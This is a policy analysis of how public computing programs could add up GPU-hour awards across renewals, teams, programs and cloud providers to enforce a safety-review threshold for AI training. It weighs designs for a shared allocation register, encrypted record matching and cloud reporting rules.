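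### A counting procedure

A program could use the following procedure for every request for more computing, including supplements and renewals.

1. Convert the hours to training FLOP for the chip the project will use.
2. Search for other awards with the same investigators, organization, funding grant or model.
3. Ask the applicant about any matches, and add together the awards that contribute to the same model.
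4. Compare the total, including the new request, with the threshold.
5. If the total crosses the threshold, hold back enough of the new hours to keep the project below it until the safety panel decides.

In the example, the renewal in month 13 would raise the project's total from 45,000 hours to 75,000. Staff could release 24,000 hours immediately and hold the other 6,000, so the team could keep working during the review.

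Software would need to do most of this. ACCESS (2026) tells researchers that it approves most requests in under 24 hours, and a manual search for every supplement would end that quick turnaround. Allocation software already stores much of the necessary information. A sample record in XSEDE's *GET //v1/projects*, a technical page on such software, includes the project's tier, its dates and the amounts allocated, used and remaining. Staff would also need to record the model and its training FLOP.

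After a project crosses the threshold, even a request for 500 more hours would send it back to the panel. The panel should therefore approve a plan and a maximum total, and review the project again only if the team wants to exceed that total or change the plan. If the panel approved up to 150,000 hours in month 13, it would next review the example project in month 25. If it then approved up to 300,000 hours, it would review the project twice in three years instead of five times.

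Lifetime counting would still add work. Suppose 1,000 projects follow the Pareto pattern used earlier and each eventually receives three times its first request. About 26 would pass 70,000 hours of computing, compared with 7 whose first request was that large. At 40 hours per review, the 19 additional reviews would take about 760 hours, spread over the life of the projects.

#### Converting the hours

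Some programs already convert their awards to a common unit. For example, slides from the NAIRR Pilot show allocations in A100-hour equivalents. At equal utilization, the trigger of 70,000 H100-hours would be about 222,000 A100-hours.

Price-based units are less suitable. Caltech charges 30 percent more for an hour on an H200 than on an H100, although the two chips have about the same peak speed for training. Prices can also vary by queue, so the program should take chip counts and running times from job records rather than from the bill.

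Transfers also require a new calculation. By the rough equivalence Illinois Computes uses, a team that moved from A100s to H100s could do about 60 percent more training with an award of the same nominal value.

ACCESS credits are harder to convert because researchers can spend them on ordinary processors, storage or several kinds of GPU. A program that assumed everyone would choose the fastest GPU would overestimate how much computing many projects use. The best time to check is when a project exchanges credits for hours on a particular machine, because the computing center already has to approve the exchange.

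### Awarded hours or used hours?

Awarded hours are easy to count in advance, but many researchers don't use all the hours they get. Suppose a team receives 50,000 hours, uses 20,000 and loses the rest when the award ends. It then asks for 40,000 more. Counting all awarded hours gives 90,000, so the team goes to the panel, although it could use at most 60,000 in total.

Counting only used hours creates the opposite problem. If the team had used 10,000 of its 50,000 hours and asked for another 30,000 while the award was still running, the count would be 40,000, including the new request. But the team could go on to use 80,000 hours without asking anyone again. The program should instead calculate

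total = hours used + hours still available + hours requested

This gives 60,000 for the team whose hours expired and 80,000 for the team that still has them.

The formula also handles extensions, which add time but no hours, by counting unused hours for as long as the team can still use them. Suppose a team receives 60,000 hours, extends the award without using any, and gets another 60,000 after 13 months. A yearly total based on award dates would count only the second 60,000, even though the team could use all 120,000 in quick succession.

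### How long should old computing count?

A strict lifetime total eventually triggers a review of harmless groups that use modest amounts of computing. A laboratory that trained new small models with 10,000 hours a year would reach 70,000 in its seventh year, even if it discarded each model before starting the next. A 12-month window would avoid this false alarm, but a patient team could then train one model for years without a review.

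The program can avoid both problems by keeping a separate total for each model. Every hour that contributed to the current model should count, however old it is, including hours spent training earlier versions that the team built on. Hours spent on abandoned models could expire after 12 months. This depends on teams disclosing the saved model they start from, and a team could falsely claim to be starting from scratch. Staff could check by asking for records from the start of training, because a new model's error starts high and falls quickly, while a model that has already been trained starts with a much lower error.

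A program could also gradually discount old hours, since better algorithms get the same result with less computing. If the computing needed fell threefold each year, 30,000 hours from a year ago would count as 10,000 today. In the three-year example, the discounted total would not pass 70,000 until month 25. But the same progress lets each new hour accomplish more, so a program that discounted old hours without lowering its trigger would allow more and more training without review. Counting old hours in full is simpler, and applicants can check the result themselves.

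The count shouldn't include computing that an outside developer used to build a public model such as Beam. Otherwise, every student who downloaded the model would need a full review.

### Which records belong together?

Each way of linking awards produces some false matches and misses some real ones.

| Link | Possible false alarm | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | A computing specialist helps lead eight unrelated projects of 10,000 hours each | A colleague leads the next request |
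| Organization | Dozens of research groups at one university together exceed 70,000 hours | A partner at another organization applies |
| Funding grant | A research center's grant supports many unrelated theses | The team continues under a new grant |
| Model | Several students separately adapt one saved model | The team gives the model a new name |

The program should search for all four links, but as with split requests, it should add hours together only when the projects contribute to the same model. In the table's first example, the specialist could explain in a few minutes that the eight projects are unrelated.

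Staff should search for everyone with a leading role, because the person who submits a request may not be the principal investigator. ACCESS lets co-investigators and allocation managers request supplements, and TACC, the Texas center, lets an investigator's delegates request increases. The leader of an ACCESS project also doesn't have to lead the grant that funds it, so searching for the principal investigator's name could miss another project under the same grant.

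#### Classes

Dahan and colleagues give the example of a class in which 150 students each use a GPU for ten hours a week over two weeks, or 3,000 GPU-hours in total. If those hours were on H100s and counted toward the instructor's total, an instructor who taught the class twice a year would pass the threshold in the twelfth year. A department with 24 such classes would pass it within a year.

Classroom hours should therefore stay out of research totals unless something looks wrong. Each student in the example needs only 20 hours, so staff should ask about an account that has used 500. An instructor could still spread a research job across all 150 accounts, but would gain only 3,000 hours, about 4 percent of the threshold. ACCESS lets instructors run any number of classroom projects, so staff should also check that each one is for a real course.

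#### Science gateways

Counting a gateway's shared account as one user would eventually trigger panel review of any popular gateway, even if thousands of people had each run only a small job. But exempting gateways would let a project leader run extra work through one without adding to the project's total.

A better rule would be to review the gateway's tools once, limit the hours available to each person, and require the gateway to report anyone who reaches the limit. The program could then count those hours toward the total for the person's other projects if they contribute to the same model. Many ACCESS gateways report nothing about their users, so ACCESS would have to make such reports a condition of renewal.

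### When a model moves to a new team

Suppose one team trains a model for 60,000 hours and privately gives it to a second team, which requests 20,000 hours to continue training it. Neither team reaches the 70,000-hour threshold for review on its own. The hours should be added up for the model across both teams, so the second team's request would bring the total to 80,000 and require a review.

If the first team had published the model, the same rule would create many false alarms, because any unrelated researcher who downloaded it and asked for 10,000 hours would reach the threshold. For people who had no part in making a published model, the count should start at zero, as it does for Beam. The original team should keep its total, which should also carry over to any new project that includes one of its members.

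Under this exception, a team could publish its model so that an accomplice could continue training it with the count reset to zero. But anyone else could then download and examine the model, so this is a poor way to develop something in secret. A private transfer is harder to detect if the second team lies about where the model came from. Staff could compare that team's first results with the hours it has used, since a model that performs well after 100 hours of supposedly new training had probably been trained before.

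The total is also incomplete if the second team gets its computing from another program, even if both teams use the same machine. NCSA's *DeltaAI Allocations* lists ACCESS, NAIRR and separate routes for Illinois researchers as ways to get time on DeltaAI, so two teams could train the same model there while each program recorded only part of the work.

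## Could programs and cloud companies keep a shared register?

If the programs that award time on DeltaAI compared their records, they could notice when two teams were training the same model there. An allocation register would make such comparisons routine by keeping a shared record of who received how much computing, from which program and for what. None of the programs described so far keeps one, although much of the information is already public or in a common database.

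### What a search can find today

ACCESS publishes its awards but not the requests, so staff at another program can see that a researcher won an award but not that the same researcher recently applied for another. NAIRR has a database of allocated projects that is separate from its public list, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025).

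European records are more useful for adding up hours because they give the size of each award, the machine and the dates. EuroHPC JU's *Towards European Digital Sovereignty* records an award of 300,000 node-hours to an Italian company to train a language model, for two months from October 2025. The listed machine is Leonardo, which has four GPUs per node, so the award comes to 1.2 million GPU-hours. But according to the abstract, the company's existing allocation on Leonardo was running out and it planned to move to MareNostrum, which has H100s. An hour there would provide about three times as much training as an hour on Leonardo's older chips. The entry also doesn't give the size of the earlier award.

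The European list also seems incomplete. EuroHPC JU shows 475 entries, while *EuroHPC AI Factories* (Axner, 2026) counts 2,334 projects that had received computing time by January 2026. If each entry is one project, the list covers about a fifth of them.

Some entries need checking too. EuroHPC JU's *Minerva v. 2* lists an award of 7 million node-hours for one Italian language model. Axner's total for all 2,334 projects is 145 million, so this award would be nearly 5 percent of everything EuroHPC had allocated since 2021. The figure may be correct, or someone may have entered it in a different unit. If software added up such figures without a human check, the total could be badly wrong.

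Britain's AI Open Access rules don't mention a public list of awards, but the UK government makes applicants declare their subsidy history, since free computing can count as a subsidy. A company's declaration might reveal other public computing it has received, though probably in pounds rather than GPU-hours. UKRI also lets each person lead only one application to the call. Staff can easily compare applications across the three UKRI routes because they all use the same portal, as Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* explains.

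A careful searcher could find one investigator's name on the ACCESS, NAIRR and EuroHPC lists, but would miss pending requests, most European awards, subsidiaries with different names and any computing rented commercially. They could rarely tell whether two projects train the same model. Some teams announce their combined computing, as OpenEuroLLM (2025) did when it received over 10 million GPU-hours on four European machines, but a team trying to hide its total would not.

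### Programs that already share software

Several American programs handle applications with the same software, the eXtensible Resource Allocation Service (XRAS). ACCESS's *XRAS* lists as clients the NAIRR Pilot, the Texas, Illinois and Pittsburgh supercomputing centers, Carnegie Mellon University and two parts of the National Center for Atmospheric Research. All clients' records are in a single database, but each client can access only its own (Hart, 2024).

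Combining those records would therefore be as much a legal problem as a technical one. Some potential clients worried about who could see and control their data, and each client now signs a service agreement with the University of Illinois. Hart also describes plans to let computing centers exchange allocation information with more than one group of programs, which would require reviewing the whole platform.

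Other parts of a register would be easy to build. Administrators can add a question to an XRAS application form without extra programming, so asking applicants about other computing for the same model would take little work. NAIRR applicants can log in with an ORCID iD, a number that distinguishes researchers who share a name. XRAS can also post awards to a researcher's public ORCID profile, but only with the researcher's permission, and someone trying to evade scrutiny would refuse.

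Usage data already crosses program boundaries. Weeden (2024), in *ACCESS Metrics*, describes a team that collects it from ACCESS, the NAIRR Pilot, the Frontera supercomputer in Texas and CloudBank, which helps researchers use commercial clouds. For ACCESS, the data includes users, projects, allocations and individual job logs. Computing centers send ACCESS their usage figures, according to ACCESS's *Roadmap Review*, and ACCESS has a separate procedure for machines it doesn't allocate. The team uses the data to study how researchers use the machines and how well the machines perform. Weeden's list of data sources doesn't include the name of the model a job trained.

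ACCESS asks Maximize applicants about their other computing, which is the most relevant question on any current form. ACCESS asks this to save scarce hours for people with no alternative, so applicants list the computing still available for the work. That list may leave out 60,000 hours already used on an earlier version of the model.

### The minimum record

A register would need far less information than an application contains.

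| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Program and award number | EuroHPC Fast Lane, award 412 | Shows staff whom to call |
| Project leaders | ORCID iDs | Separates people with the same name |
| Organization and parent company | Company registration numbers | Connects subsidiaries |
| Chip and hours | H100: 30,000 awarded, 12,000 used | Allows conversion to FLOP |
| Start and end dates | March to May 2027 | Shows which hours are still available |
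| Model and starting model | The team's own label, and "continues from Beam" | Connects awards for one model |

Proposals, reviewers' comments and copies of passports should stay with the program that collected them.

The last field is the hardest to fill in reliably because a model in training has no official name. Staff could ask for a hash, a short code calculated from a file, of the saved model a project starts from. If one project's final model has the same hash as another project's starting model, the second project continues the first. But changing a single number in the file produces a different hash, so this would identify continued projects only from honest or careless teams.

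A shared register would be small enough to keep in a spreadsheet. XRAS handled about 500 requests a quarter in 2024, according to *XRAS at 10 Years* (2024). The NAIRR Pilot has supported over 800 projects since it launched in 2024, according to NSF, and EuroHPC accumulated 2,334 projects over four years. Together they would add perhaps 3,000 records a year.

### Three ways to connect the records

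Suppose a startup trains one model with 20,000 H100-hours from Britain's Rapid Access tier, 30,000 from Europe's Fast Lane and 25,000 from a commercial cloud company. It applied for the two grants through subsidiaries in Bristol and Barcelona. The total is 75,000 hours, above the 70,000-hour trigger for safety review, but the public grants provide only 50,000.

#### A central database

Both public programs send their records to one operator. If the records include the parent company, the operator's software finds the match and reports 50,000 hours. It finds the other 25,000 only if the cloud company also sends records or the startup discloses its contract.

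Keeping all the records in one central register is the simplest design, and it lets staff search past awards whenever they discover a new connection. However, a single breach could expose every participant's records.

#### Queries between programs

Each program could instead keep its own records and answer questions from the others. When the startup applies to Fast Lane, European staff send its parent company's number to Britain and learn about the 20,000 hours. They can also ask the startup to sign a release that lets its cloud company confirm how much it has rented, but this works only if they know which cloud company to ask.

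The number of queries would be manageable. In the Pareto example used to design the tiers, 69 of every 1,000 requests were for more than 10,000 hours. If five programs together received 3,000 requests a year, and each queried the other four only about requests above that size, they would exchange about 830 queries a year, or three or four per working day. They would have to ask again at each renewal, because an answer is out of date as soon as another program makes an award.

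#### An encrypted match

Cryptography can reveal that two organizations have a customer in common without showing either one the rest of the other's list. Simply hashing company numbers isn't enough, because anyone could hash every number in a public company registry and look for matches. A safer method gives each organization a secret number, here called a and b. They convert each company number to a value x, and each raises its own list to its secret power. They then exchange lists and apply their powers to what they received. For a shared customer, the results are identical:

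(xᵃ)ᵇ = (xᵇ)ᵃ

At every step, both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by an agreed prime number. With x = 5, a = 3, b = 7 and a prime of 23, both sides get 14. Real systems use far larger numbers, so nobody can practically work out the secret powers.

Once the organizations find a match, they can add up the hours without revealing their individual figures. Each splits its figure into three random parts that add up to it, keeps one and sends out the other two.

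| Source of the hours | Part held by Britain | Part held by Europe | Part held by the cloud company | Actual hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid Access | 70,000 | −65,000 | 15,000 | 20,000 |
| Fast Lane | −20,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| Cloud contract | 5,000 | 60,000 | −40,000 | 25,000 |
| Sum | 55,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 75,000 |

Each participant announces only the sum of its column, and the three sums add up to 75,000. With only two participants, each could subtract its own hours from the total and learn the other's. A more complex version would reveal only whether the total exceeds 70,000.

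The method still wouldn't show whether the hours went into one model, so staff would have to call the startup. It would also find nothing if the participants recorded the subsidiaries under different numbers and didn't look up the parent company. For public grants, whose recipients are often named anyway, the encryption probably isn't worth the trouble. It makes more sense for cloud companies, which don't want rivals or governments to see their customer lists.

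### What cloud companies have to report

No law or proposal in the table would tell a European or British program about the startup's cloud contract.

| Measure | Who must act | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department proposal, January 2024 | Cloud companies | Identity of foreign customers, and reports on those training large models that could aid cyberattacks | Stalled |
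| Gottheimer's bill, January 2026 | Cloud companies, under rules the department would write | Identity of foreign customers | Proposed |
| Remote Access Security Act | Depends on rules the department would write | Foreigners' remote use of export-controlled technology | Passed the House in January 2026 |
| US rule on remote access to chips | Chip suppliers | Data centers that provide significant computing to companies based in China and certain other countries | In force since November 2026 |
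| EU AI Act | Model developers | Models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP | In application since August 2025 |

The American measures concern foreign users, and the European one relies on developers to report themselves. In 2024 California considered a domestic rule, SB 1047, that would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a very large model. The governor vetoed it, and the law California adopted in 2025 puts its duties on developers instead. SB 1047's threshold was 10²⁶ operations, about a thousand times the 70,000-hour trigger, so it would have missed the startup too.

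A grant program can't wait for such laws, but it can ask for invoices if an applicant's answer about rented computing looks doubtful.

### How DNA companies deal with divided orders

Companies that make DNA to order have a similar problem. A customer sends a DNA sequence and receives the molecule in the mail. Someone who wanted to make a dangerous virus could order pieces of its DNA from several companies and join them in a laboratory, so that no company saw the whole sequence. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to use a common protocol to check both customers and the sequences they order.

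*A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum and colleagues, 2024) describes SecureDNA, a free screening system that many companies can share. It checks DNA orders of 30 letters or more against a database of hazards, and it keeps customers' sequences private using cryptography related to the matching method above. The developers tried it on 67 million letters of DNA from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China.

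Shared screening of this kind can catch some split orders without anyone adding up a customer's orders, because a 200-letter piece of a dangerous virus can still contain a recognizable stretch, whichever company receives it. A 50,000-hour piece of a large training run, however, looks like any other job of that size. To recognize it, someone has to connect it with the other pieces, which requires sharing information about customers.

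The DNA system also has gaps. It can't stop orders at companies that don't screen, and a customer with a plausible reason may receive a dangerous sequence legitimately. A common standard is of limited use if companies apply it poorly. In a test that Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at MIT reported in 2024, 36 of 38 companies supplied disguised fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus.

Computing programs could still copy the idea of a shared hazard list. They could agree on which starting models and datasets require expert review, such as the biological tools that RAND rates as red, and check every application against that list. The check would work for a 400-hour request as well as a large one, and programs wouldn't have to exchange any names. It would complement a register, which would detect large total allocations but not the use of dangerous models or datasets.

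### Names, secrets and missing machines

Matching would fail often at first. ORCID iDs help with honest researchers, but anyone can open an account, so a shared iD links two applications to the same account without proving that the person is real. Companies need a different identifier, and although some have a legal entity identifier, a 20-character code used in finance that can be linked to a parent company, many startups don't. Programs would have to collect national registration numbers and ask about ownership. A person should check each match before it affects an application.

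Commercial secrecy is a stronger objection for cloud companies than for public programs. The size of a contract can show rivals that a startup is about to train a new model. Competition law is also a problem, because cloud companies that exchange customer names and sales volumes could use that information to divide up the market. They should therefore report to an independent operator, leave out prices and receive no information about one another's customers.

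Data protection law wouldn't rule out a register, but programs would need to change what they tell applicants. UKRI tells them that it shares applications with a government department that helps assess them. Sending an investigator's name to EuroHPC for safety checks would serve a new purpose and need its own legal basis and notice. Consent may be a weak basis in Europe, since applicants who need the computing can hardly refuse. ACCESS's policy already allows disclosure with the investigator's permission, so it could ask for that permission when investigators apply.

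The register would also attract spies, since it would show which teams were training large models, and where. The operator should log every search, delete records that no longer count toward a current model, and let most staff see only whether there is a match, since they don't need to browse other programs' awards.

Even a perfect register would miss computing from foreign providers that refuse to join and from machines that applicants own. A company that owns 64 H100s could use about 560,000 GPU-hours in a year without applying to anyone. Program staff could ask about such machines but would have trouble checking the answer.

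### Who could run it, and where to start

The NAIRR operations center is the best candidate to keep a register in the United States. NSF's solicitation makes it responsible for setting security requirements for users and gives it 12 months to submit a plan for handling allocations. NSF established the center in September 2026, so there is still time to include a register in that plan. The center won't receive funding to operate the computers that researchers use, so it is somewhat independent of the centers competing for projects. However, the San Diego and Texas centers that lead it have their own machines.

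The pilot's allocations group already coordinates usage reporting, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Management and Governance*, and the center could build on that group. Computing hours that NAIRR's more than 25 private partners donate through it could go into the register without a new law, even if the partners' ordinary sales stayed out. A U.S. Senate bill would require a public annual report on NAIRR's progress, but the reporting clause doesn't require a register of users.

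UKRI and EuroHPC JU could run their own registers and exchange queries with the American one. Their staff know the local company registries and privacy rules, and no government would have to hand its whole list to another.

A useful first version of the register would cover only public awards of 10,000 GPU-hours or more, starting with ACCESS and NAIRR because their records are already in one database. Applicants would also declare any commercial computing they use for the same model and allow the provider to confirm it. Someone could stay out of the register with grants of 9,999 GPU-hours each, but would need 71 of them to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

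Under this version, the European and British programs would find the startup's 50,000 public hours by exchanging queries, and the startup's declaration would add the other 25,000. If the startup hid its cloud contract, the program would miss the trigger, but it would have a signed false statement if the contract were later discovered.

A shared register may well be worth the work. In the threshold calculation, reducing the number of grants that someone could combine unnoticed from 50 to 10 saved 40 full reviews, or 400 hours, per 1,000 requests. A register that achieved the same reduction would save time overall as long as staff spent less than 24 minutes per request maintaining it. No program has measured how many related grants it currently overlooks, so a sensible first use of the register would be to search the past two years of awards for them.
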